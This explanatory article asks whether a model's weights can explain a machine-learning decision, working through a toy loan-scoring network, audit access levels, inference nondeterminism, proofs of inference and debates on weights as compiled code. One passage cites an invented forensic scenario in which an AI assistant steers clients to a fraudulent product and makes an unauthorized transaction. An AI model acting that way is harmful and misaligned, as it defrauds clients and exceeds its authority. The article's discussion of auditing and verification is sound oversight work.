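# Can access to a model's weights show why a machine learning decision was made?

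## What are model weights, and what could "why was this decided?" mean?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. In a neural network, the type of model behind current chatbots and image classifiers, the weights set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as one particular configuration of billions of these values.

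Lenders and employers use models of this kind to make or prepare decisions about people, who often want to know why a decision was made. One possible response is to give them the model's weights. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and the architecture (the layout of units and connections) together fully specify what a network does on every possible input. Anyone who has both can therefore, in principle, recalculate the model's output for the same input. Researchers disagree about whether recalculating an output helps explain it, and much of the disagreement depends on what "why" means. The disagreement matters for open-weight models, which developers publish for download, and for laws that require companies to explain automated decisions.

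### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a network far smaller than any in real use. It has three inputs: income x1, debt x2 (both in some convenient unit), and a flag x3 that is 1 if the applicant lives in certain postcodes and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden units, h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2)

h2 = ReLU(0.5·x2 + 1.2·x3 − 0.2)

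score = 1.5·h1 − h2 − 0.3

ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0. The model has eleven weights: six on the connections from inputs to hidden units, two on those from hidden units to the score, and three constants. Three of the eleven are zero, which leaves eight to look at.

An applicant from a flagged postcode has income 1.0 and debt 0.5. The forward pass, the calculation that computes the network's output from its input, first gives the units h1 = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and h2 = 0.25 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.25. The score is then 0.9 − 1.25 − 0.3 = −0.65, and the bank refuses.

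The intermediate values 0.6 and 1.25 are activations, which depend on the input, whereas the weights are the same for every applicant. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists activations among the evidence that operators of AI systems rarely keep. This matters little for the loan model, because anyone with the weights and the application form can recalculate the activations in a minute.

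Nobody typed in the 1.2 on the postcode. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not usually decide the values that the weights end up with, as Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out. Training typically starts from random weights. It runs the forward pass on past cases, measures with a loss function how far the outputs fall from the recorded outcomes, and computes for each weight a gradient: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

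new weight = old weight − step size × gradient, averaged over a small batch of cases

One such step shows how the data change a weight. Suppose our applicant's record is 1 for a good outcome or 0 for a bad one. The usual logistic function converts the score of −0.65 into a 0.34 probability of a good outcome. If the record is 1, that probability was too low. The gradient for the postcode weight is then about 0.66, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight from 1.2 to 1.13. If the record is 0, the gradient is about −0.34 and the weight rises to 1.23. Over thousands of cases these changes roughly cancel out, and the weight settles.

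### Who can see what

A person examining the bank's model may have one of several kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer. Access to training data, source code and documentation is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses nearly the same categories, but counts the ability to train the model further in custom ways as outside-the-box access. It adds that outsiders examining the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

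Usage of "white-box access" varies, which causes confusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data, so a "white-box" investigator in their sense knows much more than one in Casper and colleagues' sense. The narrower sense suits this question better because people often have the weights without the data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this as an example of fragmented access in practice, and the Open Source Initiative notes that open-weight releases do not include the training code or dataset.

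For the loan model, black-box access means submitting made-up applications and reading the results. White-box access means having the eleven numbers. Access to the training data means having the table of past cases the model was trained on. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also being able to inspect every part. They explain that the table of past cases cannot stand in for the model because the same data can produce many models, depending on the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings, and these models may differ in accuracy and fairness. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of a hiring system, where one dataset can produce either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory system. Only the trained model determines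 how the bank's system treats an applicant. But Cen and Alur add that the trained model alone does not show the developers' process and reasoning, which matter in a good deal of law.

### Four questions in one "why"

When the applicant asks the bank why it refused her, she might be asking any of four questions. The mechanism question is which internal steps turned her application into a score of −0.65. The what-if question is which changes to the application would have got her the loan. The origin question is what in the training data or procedure made the model behave this way. The justification question is whether the grounds for refusal were good or lawful. Zednik, who also uses a loan-scoring system as his example, considers a system opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge their role requires. The engineer who has to repair the model and the regulator who has to rule on it need different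 answers.

With the weights, we can answer the mechanism question completely. Income minus most of the debt gave h1 = 0.6, which added 0.9 to the score. Debt and postcode gave h2 = 1.25, which subtracted 1.25, nearly all of it because of the postcode. The constant subtracted another 0.3.

The most obvious reason the question is hard is the size of many models. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) uses "inscrutable" only for models whose rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person can't work through in their head how inputs become outputs. A model with eight non-zero numbers is well short of that point, and one with billions is far past it. Size would matter less if one could read the weights one at a time and add up the findings, but the loan model already shows why that fails.

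The effect of the postcode flag is 1.2 points for our applicant but only 1.0 for an applicant with no debt, because without the flag that applicant's h2 would be −0.2, which ReLU would raise to 0. So even in this small network, "the effect of the postcode" is not a single number. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units gives a different formula for the score. Two units allow at most four patterns, and a hundred allow up to 2^100, about 10^30. Zednik names this nonlinear interaction as a reason why knowing the individual values does so little to help anyone predict or understand what a network will do.

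The size of a single weight also means little on its own. If we double every number going into h2, so that the postcode weight becomes 2.4, and halve the weight that h2 carries into the score, every applicant gets exactly the same score as before. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their connections, changes only their order in the list. Atkinson describes the enormous number of such swaps as an obstacle for every attempt to interpret networks directly from their weights.

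The loan model also has labelled inputs (income, debt and postcode), and h1 can fairly be described as spare income. A large network's inputs may be pixels or fragments of words, and training attaches no names to its hidden units. Zednik cites evidence that deep networks represent abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights. If so, a person could know every weight and still not know what the network is representing. The complete arithmetic is available for a network of any size, but it is hard to find a much shorter description that is still true of the network.

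The what-if question is easier, and it has several correct answers at once.

| Income | Debt | Postcode flag | h1 | h2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.25 | −0.65 | refusal |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | approval |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.10 | approval |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.03 | approval |

The applicant would have got the loan if she had lived in another postcode. In her own postcode, either an income above about 1.43 or a debt below about 0.12 would have been enough. An otherwise identical applicant without the postcode flag needs an income of about 0.63, so the flag raises the income she needs by 0.8 units.

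Someone without the weights can find out that the postcode decided the case by submitting the application once with the flag at 1 and once with it at 0, then comparing the results. Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, says that what-if questions about an algorithm can always be answered, however complex the algorithm. That seems right for any single what-if question. A reader of the post objected that a handful of such answers may generalise badly, since a complex model could treat an extra $500 and an extra $501 quite differently. This cannot happen in the loan model, because more income never lowers the score. Someone with the weights can check that directly and can also solve for the 1.43 in one line, while someone with black-box access has to find it by trial and error.

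Queries can also do much to answer questions about whole groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who had to estimate how much each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. The number of queries and the computing capacity of the auditor's own method mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. But such an audit relies on the developer to report honestly what the model returned. When simulated developers substituted the model's response to a different input for the real one, access to the internals was decisive in catching them.

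The weights are much less useful for answering the origin question. Two different histories could have produced the 1.2. In one, the bank trained the model on records of whether past borrowers repaid, and borrowers from the flagged postcodes did default more often. In the other, the records showed whether loan officers had approved past applications, and for years the officers had turned people from those postcodes away whatever their finances. In both cases the training procedure receives a column of ones and zeros, and a 0 moves the postcode weight from 1.2 to 1.23 whether it stands for a default or a prejudiced refusal. If the two tables have the same entries, and training starts from the same weights and takes the cases in the same order, it ends at the same eleven numbers. Only the column's heading would then show whether the 1.2 reflects credit risk or past discrimination.

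In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied companies' claims to have removed a person's data from a trained model. They found that two datasets with no entries in common can lead to practically the same weights, because each training update uses only the average gradient over a small batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. They concluded that nobody can prove from the weights alone that training left out a given person's data.

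This result is about proof, and weights can still contain evidence of their past. Some histories make a given set of weights far more likely than others do, and Thudi and colleagues take it as known that models memorize training data, meaning that they store examples in a form that someone can extract. Eleven numbers can store very little training data, though, and someone who has only those numbers cannot tell the honest history from the prejudiced one.

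Suppose the bank opens its files and they confirm the honest version of the history. The applicant can still object that she has never missed a payment and that her neighbours' defaults should not count against her, which is a question about justification. Felten gives the example of a credit model that uses the colour of people's socks because impeccable studies link sock colour to default. Everyone can see how the model works and that the statistics support it, but many would still find it unreasonable. In the comments under the post, he adds that law tends to blur the two kinds of answer, since a judge who has to explain a sentence gives a justification even if a painful knee or bad weather influenced the result. With a machine, the cause of a decision is easier to separate from its justification.

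People who see 1.2 next to the word "postcode" may judge the model instantly, and Selbst and Barocas are wary of relying so heavily on intuition. It catches flagrant cases but is a poor guide to patterns that are merely strange, and finding those is much of what machine learning is for. They argue that judging whether a model's rules are defensible requires looking at the choices around it: what the lender set out to predict (defaults, say, or profit per customer), which data it collected, how it labelled them, and what it does with the output. They imagine one lender that automatically rejects anyone with a predicted risk of default above 50 percent, and a credit union that passes everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. The cut-off at 0 in our example is a similar choice, and it is not among the eleven weights. If the bank had sent scores between −1 and 0 to a human reviewer,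 the same weights would have given the same −0.65, but a person would have reviewed the application.

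## Do the weights alone let someone reproduce a past decision?

To recalculate a score from the loan model, we need the eleven weights, the application form, and the rule that turned the form into numbers. Suppose the applicant reported a yearly income of 40,000 and a debt of 20,000, and the bank's software divided both by 40,000 to get 1.0 and 0.5. Someone who has the weights and the form but divides by 50,000 gets a score of −0.78 instead of −0.65. The weights must also be the ones the bank was using when it made the decision. If the bank has since retrained the model and the postcode weight has fallen to 1.13, the same application scores −0.58. Both results are still refusals, but an applicant whose score was closer to 0 could get a different decision.

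Reproducing a language model's decision requires many more records, none of which are in the weights. Language models, including those behind current chatbots, produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. If the bank uses one to read applications and draft decisions, the model's input includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents the software retrieved from the bank's files, and the results of any tools it called, such as a credit check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the inference settings, the random seed, the provider's updates, and the routing (which of several models the provider sent the request to).

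A model's name also doesn't identify which version ran. Several companies host the open-weight model Kimi K2, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version on coarse statistics about how the model called tools. Someone who downloads the published weights may therefore have a different system from the one a particular host was running.

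The seed matters because a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate sampling step picks one token. Most modern serving software multiplies random noise by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the seed can generate the same noise again. But the same input often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software adds no noise and always picks the top-scoring token.

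### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose the format keeps three digits and we add 1000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, we first get 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If we add the two 4s first, we get 1008, which rounds to 1010. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

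Each unit in a large network adds up thousands of products, so the order of addition affects the last digits of almost every result. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects the common explanation that this order varies because graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. It points out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result each time, and that the forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

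The order of addition depends instead on how busy the server is. A server batches requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. When the batch is large, the software can give each GPU core whole sums to work out. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and therefore the last digits of the token scores. The model usually still picks the same token. But if two tokens are almost tied, it may pick the other one, and every later token then continues a different text.

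Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but if a model drafting a loan decision had two almost equally likely choices for the word that decides the case, repeated runs could give different decisions. The experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

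The company fixed this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, so that the software adds each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" code, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Another GPU or another version of the library may still round differently, so an investigator also needs a record of the hardware and software used.

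The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used serving program, had adopted the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring repeatable output could force a whole batch through the slower code and cut throughput by 56 percent, which may be why providers rarely offer repeatable output outside debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast code and controls the batch shapes it runs on, partly by padding. On three large models, this gave repeatable output with 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant code. Repeatability thus slows servers less than it used to, but the provider has to choose it before the decision, since few investigators will be able to find out afterwards how busy the server was.

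### Checking a recorded output

An investigator who has the weights can avoid much of this problem by checking the recorded text instead of generating it again. Karvonen and colleagues feed the model the recorded prompt and response together. At each position, they calculate which token the model would have picked, given the same seed and the recorded text up to that point. One mismatch therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later positions, and over 98 percent of tokens match exactly. For each mismatch, they measure how far the recorded token's total fell below that of the token the model would have picked. Rounding produces small gaps, and a different model tends to produce larger ones.

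They tested whether the average gap could reveal that a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each to save money. Detection was almost perfect within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

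These numbers are good enough for auditing a provider, but a refusal letter may be only a hundred tokens long. In a text that short, the check could expose a token that the stated model would never have picked, but it would probably miss a slightly altered model. If the provider saved compressed "fingerprints" of the activations when it ran the model, two tokens are enough to reveal the 4-bit compression. But a provider could write any text itself, run it through the model and record perfect fingerprints, so fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

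Successful recalculation likewise proves only that this model, with these settings, gives this output for this input. That can be valuable, including legally, because it can show that a bank refused someone its own model would have approved. But it does not prove that the bank was using this model at the time, that the recorded input is what the model received, or that the score, rather than a loan officer, determined the decision. It also answers none of the four "why" questions, although it does recover the activations, which anyone tracing the mechanism will need.

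### The records an investigator needs

Whether anyone can recalculate a past decision depends on what people kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process model that divides the investigation of AI incidents into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and sets out what each phase can achieve at three levels of access. In their invented running example, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider, the firm and a regulator all investigate.

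| Investigator | Can collect | Can preserve | Confidence in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (white-box) | Weights, training data, training and serving logs | Signed copies of the weights and data | High |
| Advisory firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, settings | Dated snapshots of these records | Medium |
| Regulator (black-box) | Inputs, outputs, timing | Transcripts and the version name the provider reports | Low |

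The provider can compare the weights with an earlier copy and look for training examples that caused the behaviour. The firm can cross-check its logs and replay inputs through the parts it controls. The regulator has to probe the system from outside or build an imitation of it. In the example, it learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field needs "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it.

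They also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations in the GPU's memory are lost first, sometimes before the request has finished. The full prompt, including everything the software added, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Logs, retrieved documents and tool records last longer if the operator keeps them, though the document store keeps changing. Weights rank eighth out of nine, just ahead of the training data, so they are among the easiest evidence to preserve, though outsiders find them among the hardest to get.

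Outsiders have the weights of an open-weight model, but the company that used it keeps the prompts and logs. A rejected applicant could have every parameter of the bank's language model and still be unable to reproduce the decision. The bank's logs, however, might show that the software had retrieved another customer's file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their scheme on real investigations, but this part of it seems hard to dispute. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

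### Checking an output without seeing the weights

Someone without the weights can also verify a calculation. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. The proof turns every step of the forward pass into equations between whole numbers, and the checker tests combinations of these equations at random points, where a false value would almost certainly show up. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

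Until recently, such proofs were too slow to produce for large models. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Karvonen and colleagues. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, with inputs of 1,024 tokens and proofs of about 18.8 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only one token of output, and FlashProve does not check random sampling.

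Sable, Solberg's system, proves a whole reply, including the sampling. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a ratio of about 71 to 93 for FlashProve, measured against the time a fast commercial-style setup takes to read the same input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists other systems with slowdowns from 24 to about 1,000 times.

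Both Sable and FlashProve replace floating point with whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem but also changes the model. Sable's whole-number version picks the same top token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's disagrees with the original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text. The proof therefore applies only to the whole-number version, and Song points out that an honest provider running the ordinary model will sometimes be unable to prove its own answer. This seriously restricts proofs of past decisions, because the provider must already have been serving the whole-number version.

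Song's alternative leaves the ordinary model running and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, to within a rounding tolerance. Its default thresholds would let a provider skip just under half of the computation every time. A chip can also sign a statement about which software it ran, but anyone checking it has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use spot checks that take milliseconds in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. To apply their method to the loan model, suppose an applicant with income 1.0 and debt 0.5 from an unflagged postcode should score 0.55, but the bank wants to refuse her and claims that h2 was 1.25 instead of 0.05. The bank has to commit to all its activations before the check starts. The checker confirms that the claimed activations give −0.65, then picks one of the hidden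 units at random and recomputes it from her form. Checking h1 would miss the lie because the values match, but checking h2 would give 0.05 and expose it. Ten independent checks would all miss it about once in a thousand times.

A random path from output to input covers only a tiny part of a large network's calculation, so the method assumes that a substantially different model would leave inconsistencies along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues found that this held for the image classifiers and the 7-billion-parameter language model they tested, and all their attempted forgeries failed. Their formal guarantee is narrower than a full proof's because it covers a provider that swaps in a model with clearly different behaviour, not every way of cheating. The spot checks also reveal some of the model's internal numbers.

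Commitments would also stop a company from using a biased model on customers and showing auditors a fair one, provided both groups check against the same commitment. But they would not reveal the bias. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could prove that it computed every refusal correctly without revealing that its model's weight on the postcode is 1.2.

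## Why do some argue that weights allow recalculation but no explanation?

A correct recalculation, or a proof of one, can leave an applicant no wiser about why the bank refused her. Some people conclude that weights can never tell her more than that. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. A model's weights, together with its architecture, specify a calculation.
2. Repeating a calculation gives its result again, and no reason for the result.
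3. The reasons for a model's behaviour lie in its training data and in its designers' choices.
4. So anyone auditing why a model made a decision needs the data and a record of those choices as well as the weights.

This version of the argument combines points from several debates. Free-software developers have mainly argued for something like the third premise and the conclusion. Support for the second premise comes from researchers who had every number in a network and still could not say how it worked.

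### Training as compiling

Programmers write readable source code, which a compiler translates into object code, or a binary, that a computer can run but people can hardly read. The free-software movement holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share their programs, and they need the source code to study and change them. In *Machine learning and copyleft*, Hartley (2016) asked a free-software mailing list about a gap in how licences protect these freedoms. Someone could privately improve a training program, train a new model on a public dataset, and publish only the model, the dataset and the software that runs the model. The GPL, the movement's best-known licence, would not oblige them to release the improved training program, so users could not retrain the model as its maker had.

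Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), replied that the training program is in effect a compiler, the dataset is its source code, and the trained model is the object code. He considered it unethical to release a model made from a privately modified dataset: "It's a compiled program, released without sources."

On this analogy, a bank that hands over its weights has handed over the equivalent of a compiled binary. But Stallman was writing about users' freedom to change software, and the best material for changing a model need not be the best for explaining one of its decisions. The FSF has since moved away from the analogy. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a set of slides on work in progress, Kooyman and Siewicz say that the parts of a machine learning system that are not software have no equivalent of source code. They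 still ask for much the same things as Stallman, namely free training data and the ability both to retrain the model from scratch and to adjust the finished one. They also consider the test data, the starting weights and settings such as the batch size important for studying a model. They leave open whether using a model whose training data is unavailable is morally justifiable.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open source, accepts that published weights give some insight into how a model decides, and that this can be enough where little is at stake. It considers them insufficient for audits in healthcare, autonomous vehicles and financial underwriting, mainly because auditors cannot find out when and where a bias entered the model without the training code or copies of the weights from earlier in training.

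That is an origin question, and the OSI's own standard for "open source AI" may only partly answer it. If the law prevents a developer from distributing the dataset, the standard allows a full description instead. For the loan model, a description could be enough to establish whether the past records showed repayments or loan officers' approvals, but an auditor who suspected errors in particular records would still need the dataset itself.

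Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, came close to voting on the analogy. It admits software to the main section of its archive only if it meets Debian's Free Software Guidelines. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the developer Mo Zhou proposed that a model with a free licence should fail the guidelines if its original training data or training program was missing. Eight other developers seconded the proposal, and discussion opened on 21 April 2025. Zhou admitted in Debian's appendix on the proposal that almost no useful existing model could enter the main section under this rule.

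On 5 May, Zhou called the proposal mature and any rival options premature. Three days later Zhou withdrew it, telling the mailing list that the community was not ready to vote. Hartman (2025) withdrew an alternative the same day, in *Withdrawing my option*, to make it harder for Debian to end up voting before it was ready. Debian therefore neither adopted nor rejected the view that weights are a binary.

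On the mailing list, Russ Allbery, who had maintained Debian's package of the backgammon program gnubg, thought the simplest and most consistent position was to treat weights as compiled output and the training data as the source. But he doubted that this was practical, because the data is often huge, hard to find, and of little interest to anyone who isn't checking a model's legal status. He had often patched gnubg's ordinary source code but had never considered changing the games used to train its neural network.

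Two of Allbery's other objections matter more for audits. With ordinary software, a sceptic can compile the published source and compare the result with the published binary. The equivalent test for a model is to repeat the training, which may cost more than Debian could spend. Training also usually involves some randomness, so the new weights may not match the old ones. Without such a test, as Allbery put it, "we don't really know if we have the real sources." A bank could hand an auditor a tidied version of its loan records, and the auditor would have trouble proving it. Even a close match would not show that the records were genuine, because Thudi and colleagues found that entirely different datasets can lead to practically the same weights.

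Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist writing on the same list, agreed that people make most changes to large models by fine-tuning, which means training the existing weights a little further. But some changes require the full dataset and the training pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the data and runs the training. He thought Debian could argue about what to require while accepting that it is better to have the data than not.

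Mahinovs (2025) replied that the pipeline is the real source code and the raw data only an intermediate product. He compared editing the data by hand to editing code that another program had generated, instead of changing that program's input. He would accept a pipeline that downloads a public web crawl, even if the crawl unpacks to 468 tebibytes (about 500 million megabytes) and Debian could never redistribute it.

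Mahinovs's point matters for the loan model as well as for software freedom. In the model's honest history, the pipeline copied the "repaid" column from the bank's database; in the prejudiced one, it copied "approved by officer". A single line of code would show which column was used. An auditor who wants to know where the 1.2 came from might learn more from that line than from thousands of past cases. If the bank's staff had entered the records incorrectly, though, the line would look correct and the auditor could find the problem only in the cases.

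The comparison with compiling continued after the proposal ended. In the talk *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025), one of the developers who had seconded the proposal, compared training data to source code, the neural network to a compiler, and the model to a program.

But the analogy supports the second premise less than it may seem to. Security analysts routinely work out what malicious programs do from the binary alone. And the Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in source code that anyone could read before researchers found it in 2014. A program is easier to explain from source code than from object code, but having the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining it.

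### A complete description that nobody grasps

The first premise is true if the input preparation, settings and software described in the previous section are also available. It doesn't follow that recalculation is all weights allow, since people can also extract training examples from some models' weights.

The second premise is ambiguous. Multiplying 37 by 43 again gives the same answer, 1,591, without showing why anyone wanted to multiply those numbers. The written working, however, does show why the answer is 1,591 and not 1,600. A network's working is also available, as activations, and for the loan model it fits in two lines. The premise therefore needs the further claim that a large network's working explains nothing to anyone.

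In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave an influential account of why weights might allow recalculation but no explanation. She separated three sources of opacity in machine learning: companies and states keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and algorithms process data with very many dimensions in a way that does not fit how people reason. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, and an expert can help those who cannot read code, but neither removes the mismatch with human reasoning.

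*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) develops the point for neural networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers have a complete description of the network because they can inspect every weight and compute anything they like from them. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

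Lillicrap and Kording explain this by compressibility, or how far a description can be shortened before it stops working. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. For Go, nobody knows a short set of rules that plays well. However many rules a player has learned, the ones left out still matter. Recognizing objects seems closer to Go, because many facts about objects don't follow from any general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. Researchers had compressed networks for a standard image-recognition test to about 100,000 parameters and could not readily go lower, and people could not make sense of even the compressed networks. They conclude that, for now, people understand a network best through the architecture, learning rule and loss function that produced it.

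This supports the second premise well if the question is how a network works as a whole, but the applicant is asking about a single decision. A Go player can often say why one move was good (it saved these stones) although nobody can write down short rules for the entire game. Similarly, a model with no short overall description may still make some decisions for reasons that a person can state briefly. Whether tracing a network's internal steps can reveal such reasons is an empirical question. Lillicrap and Kording did not rule it out, and they thought people might one day understand an image-recognition network, partly because researchers "can run any experiment" on it.

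People also cite the legal article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) for the view that disclosure explains little. The article argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. Disclosure is often unnecessary because an operator can use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, like those in the previous section, to show that it applied the same rule to everybody. The article calls this procedural regularity and adds that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one.

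Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing code is insufficient, partly because even experts struggle to predict what software will do from reading it. With machine learning, the code also reveals only the learning method, not the decision rule that the method derived from the data. In the loan model, the code would contain the step size and the loss function but not the weight of 1.2. The weights are the missing rule, so on this point the article supports asking for them.

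Some of their other worries do apply to weights. People may doubt that the bank used the disclosed rule in their own case, and the rule may be one that no human can explain.

### Experimenting on a model

The second premise fails for what-if questions, because an investigator with the weights can do more than repeat the original calculation. She can run the model on an application that differs in one respect. For our applicant, both hidden units are on, and the eleven weights reduce to a single formula:

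score = 1.5 × income − 1.7 × debt − 1.2 × flag − 0.1

This gives the −0.65 again, confirms that she would have got the loan in another postcode, and shows that an extra unit of debt lowers the score by more than an extra unit of income raises it. The weights also show that the formula stops being valid where one of the units switches off. Nobody could work any of this out from the refusal letter. "You would have got the loan in another postcode" is a reason in the ordinary sense of the word, although it doesn't explain why the postcode counts. A large network of ReLU units also has a formula of this kind around each input, but the formula may have many thousands of terms and stop holding after a tiny change to the input.

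*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay about what researchers have found inside neural networks, points out that nobody can give a human judge the same case again with only the defendant's name changed. Researchers approximate this test by comparing many similar cases, which is expensive. The essay contrasts this with a model, where the test takes one more run of the same weights. This is slightly too optimistic for a language model, because the rounding effects described earlier can change an answer even when the input stays exactly the same. An investigator has to rule that out, with repeatable software or many runs, before concluding that the name changed the answer.

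Such tests need only black-box access, so they show that the second premise is wrong about working models in general, though not about printed results. Access to the weights also lets people change the model's internals and test it without relying on the provider's honesty.

In a comment on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, mb (2025) mocked the idea that users need only the final model, since one could say the same of any closed-source binary. Another reader, kleptog, answered that people can only run a binary, whereas the weights "contain everything there is about the model", and people can study them, modify them and build new models from them. A third reader objected that even experts have trouble fixing a particular fault in a model or finding out why it behaved as it did.

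The loan model supports kleptog's claim. The bank can raise our applicant's score to 0.55 by changing the postcode weight from 1.2 to 0, without retraining the model. But kleptog doesn't distinguish between the weights containing something and a person being able to find it. The third reader's objection is about finding it, which is much harder in a large model. The claim is also false for the model's history, since the weights don't show where the 1.2 came from.

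Commenters in a second LWN thread discussed bias. In *Back to basics*, pabs (2025) complained that companies that hide where their data came from prevent others from checking it for biases. Another commenter preferred filtering misogyny out of the data to trying to train it out of finished weights, but thought further training might correct the under-representation of a group. A third replied by citing Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model whose responses described it as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature. The demonstration shows that people can find and alter something meaningful inside a large model without changing its data. However, the researchers changed the model's activations rather than its weights, and making its responses focus on a bridge is probably easier than removing a prejudice that affects many of them in small ways.

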